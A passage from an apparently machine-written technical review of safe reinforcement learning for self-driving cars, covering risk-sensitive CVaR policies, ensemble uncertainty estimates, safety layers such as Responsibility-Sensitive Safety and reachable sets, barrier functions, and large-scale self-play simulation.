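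| Method | Unsafe events in training | Who bore the risk | What safety depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction limits (Isele and colleagues) | No collisions in 20,000 trials | Nobody (simulation) | Other drivers behave as predicted |
| HACO (Li, Peng and Zhou) | About 30 | Nobody (simulation) | The supervisor reacts in time |
| COX-Q (Li, Kooij and Spaan) | 1,123 to 1,794 per scene | Nobody (simulation) | Accurate cost estimates |
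| DiDrive (Guo and colleagues) | None, but an unknown number in the data | Nobody (simulation) | Recordings cover what the car will meet |
| Twizy (Kendall and colleagues) | 11 episodes that ended early | Mainly the safety driver | Low speed, a private road and an alert driver |
| Campus car (Li, Wang and colleagues) | Not reported | The driver and other road users | The driver reacts in time |

In a simulator, safe exploration may do harm by depriving the car of practice in near-dangerous situations. Its main benefit there is faster learning, as with HACO.

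The case for training on real roads is that simulators are inaccurate. Li, Wang and colleagues list differences between simulation and reality in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and sensor noise. In the SMARTS simulator, other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling, which Li, Kooij and Spaan blame for the high collision rates in overtaking. The thousands of takeovers from production cars also show that a system can still have much to learn after release.

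But this is mainly an argument for learning from real driving, which doesn't require a car to experiment in traffic. The production cars in the study by Ren and colleagues drove as well as they could, and the developers then retrained the system on the recordings. A few hours of supervised exploration would add few examples of rare dangers to such data, and after each takeover nobody can tell whether the car would have recovered by itself. The campus experiment shows that a car can learn on public-facing roads within hours. To show that the risk was worthwhile, the experiment would also have had to test a car trained in simulation on the same routes.

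## How does a policy allow for rare bad outcomes and for its own ignorance?

A driving policy faces two kinds of uncertainty, and more training can reduce only the second. **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from chance in the traffic, such as whether an oncoming driver will yield. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from a lack of experience. For example, a policy trained only on a one-way highway can do little better than guess what happens next when it meets an oncoming car. A policy needs an estimate of how bad an action's outcomes can be to allow for chance, and a way to detect when its estimates are unreliable to allow for ignorance.

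### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

Suppose that 98 of 100 assertive left turns return 10 and the other 2 end in a crash and return −50, while every cautious turn returns 7. Assertive turns return 8.8 on average, so a policy that maximises the average return takes the assertive turn.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 5%, the worst five assertive turns are the two crashes and three ordinary turns:

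(2 × (−50) + 3 × 10) / 5 = −14

The cautious turn still scores 7, so a policy that maximises the 5% CVaR chooses it. The general formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

where Z is the return and F⁻¹(τ) is its τ-quantile, the value below which a share τ of the returns fall. For the assertive turn, F⁻¹(τ) is −50 for τ up to 0.02 and 10 above that. At α = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average. In this example the preference switches at α = 0.4, with the cautious turn ahead for any smaller α.

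Kushwaha and colleagues class CVaR as a risk-sensitive criterion, separate from explicit constraints such as expected-cost limits. CVaR sets no fixed limit on the crash rate, and the rate it allows depends on the rewards. If the assertive turn crashes with probability p (below 5%), its average return is 10 − 60p and its 5% CVaR is 10 − 1,200p, so each crash counts 20 times as much in the CVaR as in the average. The assertive turn has the better average if it crashes less than once in 20 turns, but the better CVaR only if it crashes less than once in 400.

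Calculating CVaR requires the whole spread of returns. **Distributional reinforcement learning** estimates this spread, usually as a set of quantiles for each action. Training raises the estimate of the τ-quantile with weight τ when a sampled outcome lies above it, and lowers it with weight 1 − τ when the outcome lies below. For the 5% quantile the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, so the upward and downward adjustments balance when 19 out of 20 outcomes lie above the estimate. Each sampled outcome is the latest reward plus a discounted quantile estimate for the next state, so the program learns partly from its own earlier estimates.

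### The price of caution at a blind intersection

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) tested CVaR on a 12-metre truck that has to cross a road in SUMO while obstacles block its view. Every second, the policy chooses whether the truck stops, keeps its speed or goes. The crossing cars ignore the truck, which is unrealistic but makes differences between policies easier to see. Each policy drove 1,000 test episodes, and the results are averages over five training runs.

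In sparse traffic, the policy that maximised the average return drove through at full speed unless it saw a car. It collided in 10.8% of episodes and took 15.8 seconds to cross. A policy trained on the worst half of outcomes (α = 0.5) slowed down near the blind spot. It collided in 0.1% of episodes and took 24.0 seconds.

The reward explains much of the reckless driving. Crossing earns 10 points, a collision loses 10, and the discount factor is 0.95 per second. The average times and collision rates give the fast policy a discounted return of roughly 3.5 and the slow one 2.9. The fast policy therefore did what the reward favoured, and CVaR made up for a collision penalty that was too small. A larger penalty could have had a similar effect, but Hoel and colleagues argue that rewards of very different sizes disrupt training.

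In denser traffic, more caution again meant fewer collisions and slower crossings:

| Policy | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-learning (estimates only the average) | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantiles, maximises the average | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Quantiles, worst 50% | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Quantiles, worst 10% | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Quantiles, maximises the average but stops when the spread is large | 0.2% | 39.2 s |

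The policy in the last row stops before the intersection if the variance of the predicted returns exceeds a threshold. It matched the collision rate of the most cautious CVaR policy and crossed about six seconds faster. Developers can adjust this threshold after training, whereas CVaR requires a new training run for each α.

The retraining is necessary because the learned returns depend on how the policy will drive later. Suppose the truck approaches the intersection at moderate speed. If the policy tends to rush across, the predicted returns reflect crashes that a cautious policy would avoid by stopping at the line. Applying CVaR to those predictions would penalise the moderate speed for a risk that the cautious policy never takes.

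### Are the predicted risks real?

The lower collision rates show that CVaR changed the driving, but they don't show whether the predicted spreads were accurate. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked such predictions in simple video games, where a program can restart from the same situation thousands of times. From each situation, Prasad continued the game 2,000 times after each of the two best actions and compared the actual returns with the predicted ones.

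The audit covered three methods, including implicit quantile networks, which Hoel and colleagues used for the truck. Depending on the game, between 40% and 79% of this method's largest predicted differences in risk proved wrong when checked against actual returns. In one game, choosing by predicted CVaR found the safer action in 79% of the situations flagged as riskiest, compared with 42% when choosing by the average. In another, it found the safer action in only 47%, compared with 73% when choosing by the average. For a related quantile method, Prasad also tried averaging five networks and training on CVaR, but neither made the predictions reliable.

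The same audit gave very different results in a control task built around gambles of known size, where the predictions identified the safer action almost every time. A blind intersection where one in ten crossings ends in a crash probably resembles the control task more than the games. It is much less clear whether the predictions would be as good for a policy that crashes in one in 10,000 crossings.

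### How disagreement reveals an unfamiliar situation

A wide spread of returns does not show that a situation is unfamiliar. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a coin. After thousands of flips of a fair coin, a distributional method correctly gives heads and tails equal probability, so its spread remains as wide as possible even though there is almost no doubt left about the probability of heads.

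To measure that kind of doubt, developers can train an **ensemble**, several networks that each learn from a different random part of the same experience. The networks should agree where they have plenty of data, but they may also agree where they have little. For example, if a task has produced no rewards so far, every network may predict zero everywhere, including in states the program has never visited.

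Osband and colleagues therefore add a **randomised prior** to each network k:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β × p_k(s, a)

Q_k is the estimated return of action a in state s. Training adjusts f_k, while p_k is a second network whose random weights never change, and β sets its influence. In familiar states, f_k learns to cancel out p_k. In unfamiliar states it has had no chance to, so the different priors pull the estimates apart. With three networks and β = 1, the estimates might look like this:

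| Situation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 + 3 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 7 − 4 = 3 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 | 3.6 |

The mean is 8 in both situations, so only the disagreement distinguishes them. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, here 0 and 0.44. The policy can reject any action for which this number exceeds a threshold, and use a fixed fallback action if it rejects them all.

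### Stopped, speeding and oncoming vehicles

An early driving test of this idea is Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*. An ensemble of ten networks learned to drive a truck with a trailer on a simulated three-lane, one-way highway, among cars travelling at 15 to 35 metres per second. In familiar traffic the coefficient of variation settled around 0.01, so the team set the threshold at 0.02. The fallback was to stay in lane and brake at 4 metres per second squared.

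The team then presented the truck with vehicles that it had never met in training:

- **A stopped car ahead, with slower traffic blocking the next lane.** A standard deep Q-learning policy braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's disagreement exceeded the threshold as soon as the car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the fallback stopped the truck in time.
- **A car approaching from behind at 55 metres per second in the next lane.** The standard policy changed lanes in front of it and caused a crash. The ensemble rejected the lane change (0.025) but accepted gentle braking (0.015), then changed lanes once the car had passed.
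- **Oncoming vehicles.** The coefficient of variation was above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

These are individual cases, so they give no collision rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) reports repeated tests at intersections. The fallback gave way to other traffic and could brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, about the limit for a car on a dry road. It prevented all collisions in 100 familiar test episodes, and most collisions when crossing cars drove at up to 20 metres per second instead of the 8 to 12 used in training.

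Ensemble Quantile Networks, the method named in the 2021 study's title, combines an ensemble with quantiles. Without a fallback, it collided in 0.9% of familiar episodes in the dense-traffic truck test and took 32.0 seconds to cross. With a fallback that stopped the vehicle when predicted returns varied widely, collisions fell to 0.3%, but crossing took 47.2 seconds. Also stopping when the networks disagreed eliminated the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds.

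Hoel and colleagues also raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 metres per second. Collisions increased with speed when the policy had no fallback. A strict limit on disagreement prevented this increase, but with an ensemble that did not learn quantiles, more episodes ended with the truck still waiting.

### A 2026 framework that uses both kinds of uncertainty

In these experiments, the policy either drives normally or hands over to the fallback. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the car's caution gradually. The framework, called RUDC, has five networks with randomised priors, and each network learns 32 quantiles. Training maximises the average of the networks' 25% CVaRs.

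The framework measures ignorance by the standard deviation of the five CVaRs, and chance by the spread of returns within the worst 25%. Total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares. A safety layer changes the policy's steering and acceleration as little as possible to keep a distance from vehicles and road edges. It relaxes this distance condition when total uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and tightens it when total uncertainty is above that.

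Li, Yu and colleagues tested RUDC in highway-env at an intersection without signals. One test mixed left turns, right turns and straight crossings at around 20 vehicles per kilometre. The other was an unprotected left turn at around 30 vehicles per kilometre. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules that ends the episode. These are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Mixed: success | Mixed: violations | Left turn: success | Left turn: stuck | Left turn: violations |
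|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 75.4% | 21.1% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 74.5% | 12.4% | 67.8% | 9.4% | 23.1% |
| Recovery RL (switches to a backup policy) | 43.0% | 15.0% | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer (corrects actions) | 88.5% | 11.5% | 81.6% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| RUDC without its safety layer | 89.4% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| RUDC with a fixed safety layer | 9.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
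| RUDC | 92.3% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

RUDC had the highest success rate in both tests, and a second version with a different safety formula did about as well. Three other baselines, not shown here, had more violations. Even with RUDC, about one left turn in 13 ended in a violation. The safety layer roughly halved the violation rate from 15.5%, but the car got stuck in more episodes.

The results do not show how much of this gain comes from measuring uncertainty. The fixed safety layer was so strict that the car hardly moved. The team had tuned such layers for the fewest violations, a goal that favours standing still. The adaptive layer is looser in about 95% of situations. A slightly looser fixed layer might have achieved much of the same gain, but the comparison does not include one.

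In another case, three crashed vehicles blocked the intersection. The measured uncertainty rose sharply as the car approached, and the safety layer made it brake, creep around the wreckage and yield to another vehicle. This is more useful than just stopping, but it is a single example.

### Networks can agree and still be wrong

The networks in an ensemble share the same inputs and learn from the same simulator, so an error in the simulator can affect all of them. Suppose every simulated driver stops at red lights. The networks will all have been trained on thousands of cars that approach a red light at normal speed and stop. If a real driver runs the light after a similar approach, the networks will all predict that it is safe to go. The unfamiliar vehicles in the Hoel experiments were easier to detect because their speed or direction of travel was outside the training range.

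Good performance in familiar traffic does not show that the detector works. Hoel and colleagues found that the number of networks and the value of β had little effect on ordinary driving but a large effect on whether the ensemble recognised dangerously fast cars. The right β also depends on the size of the rewards, and their three studies used β values of 50, 1 and 300.

The best evidence that uncertainty predicts failure in varied traffic comes from Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They measured uncertainty as how much a single network's outputs disagreed when parts of it were randomly switched off, then sorted about 113,000 simulated drives on Waymo maps by that measure. The share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal was 1.0% in the least uncertain tenth and 15.0% in the most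 uncertain tenth.

This relationship is strong, but a fallback based on it would make many mistakes. About 85% of the most uncertain tenth of drives succeeded, so most interventions there would have been unnecessary. If the three kinds of failure rarely overlap, the overall failure rate was about 3.6%, so that tenth contained only around 40% of all failures.

An action can have high predicted risk but low epistemic uncertainty, so some methods use both as warning signals. In robot experiments, *SEVI* (2026) found that intervening based on both signals gave a better balance of safety and performance than using either alone. RUDC also combines the two, but its safety layer relaxes when both are low, so the car loses some protection if its networks wrongly predict low risk with low uncertainty.

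### Where should the threshold be?

Familiar driving can show how often a threshold causes false alarms. In the 2020 intersection study, 99% of the values in familiar traffic were below 0.15. The policy made four decisions per second, so a threshold of 0.15 would have caused a false alarm about every 25 seconds. The team chose 0.2 and left a more systematic way of setting the threshold to future work.

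Familiar driving cannot show how many dangers a threshold misses. Measuring that requires examples of dangerous situations, and developers can only collect those they have thought of or already met. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of power grids, describes a more disciplined procedure. It collects held-out situations in which the learned controller performs much worse than a reference, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, fails to trigger the fallback. The same procedure could work for cars, but the 5% would apply only to dangers similar to those collected.

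Li, Yu and colleagues criticise fixed thresholds because these depend on the scenario and have to be set by hand. Their method adjusts gradually instead of switching suddenly, but someone still has to choose the percentiles and how strongly the safety layer responds.

### When braking is not safe

Hoel and colleagues recognised in 2021 that a truck that always stopped when uncertain could stop in the middle of the intersection and cause more collisions. Their fallback therefore stops the truck only if it can still do so before the stop line. Otherwise the truck carries out the policy's original choice, even though the policy's uncertainty about that choice triggered the fallback. This leaves the truck unprotected in the intersection, where it is most exposed.

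Braking also does little against an oncoming vehicle in the same lane, and a sudden stop on a highway endangers the cars behind. A learned backup policy is not necessarily better. In the dense left turn, Recovery RL got stuck in almost half of the episodes and still had a violation in about one in six.

Hoel and colleagues suggest planning a safe stop with optimal control, which calculates a path and speed for the situation. A fallback can also be learned during training. In *PROOF* (2026), a legged robot learns to walk without its camera and relies on this skill when its visual estimate of the ground becomes unreliable. A car cannot drive without seeing the road, but it could practise creeping forward with a limited view or pulling over in traffic.

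Developers can also use uncertainty before the car is on the road, to find situations the policy needs to practise more. Marvi and colleagues do this by rewarding half of the simulated vehicles for making their neighbours more uncertain, which produces difficult encounters that nobody has to design. A false alarm at this stage uses some computing time instead of causing an unnecessary stop in traffic.

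## Can a separate check block unsafe actions?

A **safety layer**, also called a shield, uses a model of the car and the surrounding traffic to check whether a proposed action could lead to a collision, and replaces the action if it could. Unlike the fallbacks in the previous section, which take over when a policy's own estimates look unreliable, it does not depend on those estimates. According to Krasowski (2024), the main reason for adding a safety layer is that rewards and cost limits make a policy safe only on average and do not guarantee safety in situations unlike those in training.

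The check has to look further ahead than the action itself. Accelerating towards a stationary queue causes no collision in the next half second, but it may leave the car too fast to stop. A common design therefore checks each action together with an emergency manoeuvre:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as a lane change.
2. The layer calculates the car's path and adds an emergency manoeuvre at the end, usually braking to a standstill.
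3. It compares the whole path with all the positions that other road users could reach, according to the model.
4. If the path stays clear of them, the car carries out the action and the layer stores the emergency manoeuvre. Otherwise the car carries out the manoeuvre stored at the previous step.

The stored manoeuvre is still safe because the layer checked it one step earlier. A car that starts with a safe manoeuvre available therefore always has one, as long as the model is right. The layer must never accept an unsafe action, even if that means rejecting some safe ones.

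### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of dealing with unsafe actions. Suppose the policy would like to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²), but the highest safe value is 0.5:

| Method | What the car does | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy can choose only among safe actions, so it never proposes 2 | Exploration keeps its usual pattern, but the layer has to find most of the safe actions first |
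| Replacement | The car brakes, or takes a random safe action | A fixed fallback gets too much practice; random choice spreads practice over all safe actions |
| Projection | The car accelerates at 0.5, the nearest safe value | The policy practises mostly at the edge of what is safe |

Masking is simple when the list of actions is short. If the policy would change left with probability 50%, stay in lane with 30% and change right with 20%, and the left lane is unsafe, the other two probabilities rise to 60% and 40%. Replacement needs only one safe action, so it is the quickest to calculate. Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves a smaller safe range at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the car with almost no choice.

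Replacement and projection also complicate the training signal. If the policy proposes to accelerate but the layer brakes instead, and the outcome is good, ordinary training credits the proposal to accelerate. Krasowski and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives on a simulated drone. Penalising the policy whenever the layer intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the action the drone actually carried out improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement.

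Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods (replacement, projection and masking) on the drone and on an inverted pendulum, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. The algorithms never broke a safety limit with any of these methods, but without one they still did after training had settled. Replacement earned the highest reward on average. This ranking may not hold in traffic, because neither task includes other road users, whose behaviour is the hardest part of driving to model. In a car-following study they cite, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

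### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called **Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS), which a safety layer can enforce. The rules turn the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. The basic one gives the minimum distance behind another car:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead)

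v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout the response time and then brakes at only b_own, while the front car brakes at b_lead from the start. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a_acc is 2 m/s², b_own is 4 m/s² and b_lead is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 21 metres per second, and then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The Intelligent Driver Model with its common settings has a shorter target gap of 32 metres at this speed.

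The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| The rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 57 m |
| The front car hits an obstacle and stops instantly | 65 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would cover every case, but it would mean treating each moving car ahead as if it were parked, and traffic could not flow normally.

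The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car in front works by induction, starting from a safe distance. If the distance becomes too short, the rear car must respond as assumed in the formula, which guarantees that both cars can stop without touching. The rear car may drive normally again only once the distance is safe, and then the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for travel along the lane.

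Similar rules cover sideways distance, oncoming cars, intersections and pedestrians. The rules set a separate upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration for each nearby vehicle, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest. These limits cannot contradict each other because no rule requires a car to speed up for someone behind it. In the CARLA intersection described earlier, a cyclist crosses ahead while another car follows one metre behind. RSS requires the ego vehicle to brake for the cyclist and puts the driver behind at fault for the short gap, but the car behind may still hit the ego vehicle.

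### All the places another car could reach

RSS relies on formulas for particular kinds of encounter. **Set-based prediction** calculates a **reachable set**, which contains every position a vehicle could occupy at a given time without exceeding its physical limits or breaking certain traffic rules. By contrast, the prediction that Isele and colleagues used to restrict exploration starts from one expected path and adds a margin.

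A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² will be 26 to 34 metres further along the road after one second, and 44 to 76 metres after two. The range of possible positions grows with the square of the time, from 8 metres to 32. If two such cars are an ordinary 40 metres apart in the next lane, then after two seconds the car behind could have advanced 76 metres and the car in front only 44, which leaves just 8 metres between them that neither can reach.

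Calculating these sets exactly is rarely possible. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a very general method, becomes impractical beyond about four state variables. Safety layers for cars therefore use simple shapes that contain the true set, which is safe but makes the car more cautious.

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, tested the idea on 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German highways. They removed one vehicle from each recording of about 12 seconds and made its final position the policy's goal. The policy could change left, change right or continue in its lane. For each option, the layer planned a path, added full braking at the end and compared the result with the reachable sets of the surrounding vehicles. It masked the options that failed, and if none passed, a verified cruise control took over.

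They trained two kinds of network, one with a memory of earlier situations and one without:

| Policy | Collisions caused by the car | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Without memory, no safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory, safety layer | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory, safety layer | 0% | 75.4% |

The layer prevented every collision that would have been the car's fault, in both training and testing, but the car reached its goal less often. Krasowski and colleagues did not count collisions in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

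They also switched the layer on or off after training. With it off, policies that had trained with it crashed in 23% and 27% of tests, compared with about 1% for policies that had trained without it. The policies trained with the layer had never experienced a dangerous situation, so they had not learned to avoid one. With a layer added only for the tests, the policies trained without one caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of cases, as often as the best policy trained with one.

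With the layer, each training step took about 49 times as long. Training needed only a third as many steps, but the total computing time was still about 16 times as long. For a car that learns in simulation, this is a good argument for adding the layer only after training.

### Barrier functions

A **control barrier function** h describes safety with a single number, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, require every action to satisfy

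h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state)

where η is between 0 and 1. If h is at least zero now, it will be at least zero at the next step, so the car never leaves the safe region. With η = 0.1, the car may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step, which makes it slow down gradually as it approaches the limit. With η = 1, the condition does not restrict the car until the next step would take it past the limit.

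A simple barrier for car following is h = gap − 2 − 1.5 × speed, with the gap in metres and speed in metres per second. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34 metres behind a car travelling at 18 m/s, so h is 2. Over the next 0.1 seconds, the closing speed reduces h by 0.2, and each m/s² of acceleration would reduce it by about 0.155 more. Here the condition requires h to stay at or above 1.8, so the car may not accelerate at all. If the policy proposes 1 m/s², the layer changes it to 0, the nearest permitted value. If the gap were 32 metres, h would be 0 and the car would have to brake at about 1.3 m/s² or harder.

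The condition may require more braking than the car can produce. When h is 0 and the car ahead is 15 m/s slower, the car would have to brake at almost 10 m/s². Cheng and colleagues therefore let the action fall short of the condition by an amount ε, which the program keeps as small as possible. h can then drop as low as −ε/η. With η = 0.1 and a largest shortfall of 0.05, the car could come half a metre closer than intended.

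These methods also let the program learn how the real system differs from its model, and add a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A margin of two standard deviations gives a probability of 95%, which is far too low for a claim about avoiding crashes unless the model's errors are small and harmless.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on car following, in a simulation where the vehicles exchanged data by radio. The car stayed within the safe region throughout training and learned faster than with the same algorithms alone. The layer's earlier corrections guide the policy, so the policy gradually needs fewer corrections. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, has a similar aim. Its barrier function adjusts throttle and brake together and adds a penalty during training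 for each unsafe action the policy proposes.

Finding a suitable h is difficult. Car following involves one gap and two speeds, but at an intersection h would have to account for several moving vehicles whose routes may cross. Krasowski and colleagues note that there is no simple recipe for this.

### What exactly do the proofs guarantee?

For RSS and for the layers based on reachable sets, the proven claim is that the car will not cause a collision, provided that:

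- it starts in a situation from which the layer knows a safe way out
- it brakes and steers at least as well as the model assumes
- its perception reports every relevant road user, with errors no larger than the model allows
- other road users stay within the assumed limits on their behaviour
- the check finishes in time

The vehicle model in the highway experiment assumed a maximum deceleration of 11.5 m/s² for every vehicle and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. At equal speeds of 20 metres per second, these values give a safe distance of 6.4 metres, compared with 40 metres in the RSS example. Each distance is provably safe under its own assumptions. But if worn tyres limited the car behind to 8 m/s², it would need 14 metres, and the proof for 6.4 metres would no longer apply.

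**Perception.** Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian its sensors have missed. The layer receives data showing an empty road and, given that data, correctly classifies any speed as safe. With the response time and braking from the RSS example, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. If the sensors first detect the pedestrian at 15 metres, a car that responds exactly as the rules require could still hit the pedestrian at 6.6 metres per second, or 24 km/h. Harder braking might prevent the collision, but the proof does not guarantee it.

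A separate check could miss an unsafe action if it uses the same faulty data as the driving policy. The Waterloo thesis describes one source of such data, an attack that tampers with what a car-following policy perceives so that the policy acts confidently in dangerous situations.

Hidden road users are a harder case because the car can miss them even when its sensors work perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that assumed the worst about every spot it cannot see would crawl past every parked van. A usable rule has to assume a maximum speed for anyone who emerges, and a running child may exceed it.

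RSS may not prevent a crash if another driver fails to brake as it assumes. When two cars approach each other in one lane at 20 metres per second, and both are assumed to brake at 4 m/s², RSS requires a distance of 131 metres. If the wrong-way driver does not brake, the ego vehicle needs almost six seconds and 65 metres to stop, while the other car travels 115 metres in that time. They collide before the ego vehicle has stopped. The theorem still holds because the wrong-way driver caused the crash, but it does not protect the passengers. RSS does require a car to swerve or brake further if it can avoid a crash without causing another, but there may be no room.

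A check that uses set-based prediction can fail when another car drives the wrong way. The highway layer assumes that vehicles do not drive backwards, so a wrong-way car soon leaves its predicted set, and the layer may approve a lane change straight into its path.

Under RSS, a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. A car with no at-fault collisions can therefore still have seriously injured people.

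Developers can test the assumptions by checking whether every movement in recorded driving falls within the predicted limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* also derives monitors from the formal model to detect when simulated driving departs from it. Such tools can reveal a wrong assumption, but recordings don't include every possible behaviour, and a warning on the road may come too late.

### The price of caution

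The drawback was much greater in city traffic than on the highway. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, used recordings from three intersections in Aachen. Its safety layer makes two checks. The lane check keeps a safe distance from vehicles in the car's current lane and the lane it is moving into. The intersection check keeps the car out of any area that another vehicle could reach at the same time. In an emergency, the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates out of the intersection and then stops, so that it does not stop halfway across.

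The first number in each cell is the share of test drives that reached the goal, and the second is the share with a collision caused by the car:

| Intersection | No check | Lane check only | Intersection check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 66% / 4.1% | 76% / 1.9% | 43% / 4.5% | 30% / 0% |
| Frankenburg | 44% / 7.2% | 55% / 4.6% | 30% / 4.9% | 25% / 0% |
| Heckstraße | 75% / 1.4% | 71% / 2.4% | 52% / 2.4% | 29% / 0% |

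With both checks, the car caused no collisions in about 1,450 test drives, but it failed to reach its goal in at least 70% of them. The test was also easier than the real scenes because Krasowski and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists and hidden vehicles, as well as a fourth intersection where the car mostly stopped.

Much of the loss comes from not relying on other drivers. If an unprotected left turn takes four seconds, an oncoming car at a steady 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. It could also accelerate, so the intersection check needs a gap of more than 60 metres. RSS lets a car without priority enter if the other car can still stop in time, which takes about 40 metres with the earlier values. The smaller gap keeps traffic moving, but the turning car depends on the oncoming driver paying attention.

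Krasowski and colleagues expect that building more traffic rules into the prediction would reduce the caution. In their tests, the lane check alone raised the success rate by ten percentage points at two intersections and reduced collisions there, probably because the policy had fewer bad options to explore. At Heckstraße it did slightly worse than no check on both measures, and it did not eliminate collisions anywhere.

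More recent methods adjust the safety margin to the situation. With the adaptive safety layer in the RUDC framework, described in the previous section, the car got stuck in 6% of dense left turns, compared with 88% with the fixed layer. Among the turns in which the car did not get stuck, 8% ended in a violation with the adaptive layer and 29% with the fixed one.

The method Hu and colleagues tested on the left turn also widens the margin when its traffic model is uncertain. But it multiplies the extra margin by a random number that is sometimes close to zero, so it encourages caution without guaranteeing a minimum distance.

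Both adaptive methods lose the formal guarantee because their margins depend on a learned estimate of uncertainty, which can be low when the danger is high. A developer could set a small fixed margin as a minimum, but proving that margin safe would again require assumptions about braking, perception and other drivers.

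## Can very large amounts of simulated driving replace explicit safety methods?

Cost limits, cautious exploration and safety layers are all additions to ordinary reinforcement learning. An alternative is to keep the algorithm and reward simple and train the policy on far more simulated driving. Supporters expect that a policy with enough practice among enough different drivers will rarely have to choose between making progress and avoiding crashes. Sceptics reply that a policy learns only what the simulator contains and the reward measures, so the car still needs explicit limits for everything else.

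### How GIGAFLOW works

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The team built GIGAFLOW, a simulator at Apple that trains by **self-play**, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles and the policy learns from all of them. GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 vehicles in each world. In under ten days the policy drives 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, which costs under $8,000 at the quoted price of less than $5 per million km.

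The simulator is fast because it doesn't draw images. Each car receives the positions, speeds and sizes of up to 20 nearby road users, along with points on the lanes and road edges, stop lines and traffic lights. It receives no information about where the others are going.

If every copy drove the same way, the policy would learn to deal with only one kind of driver. GIGAFLOW therefore varies several things at random:

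- **Reward weights.** Each waypoint or destination is worth 1 point. A collision costs between 0 and 3 points, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. Other weights cover red lights, leaving the road, comfort and lane position. Some cars therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each car knows its own weights but not those of the others.
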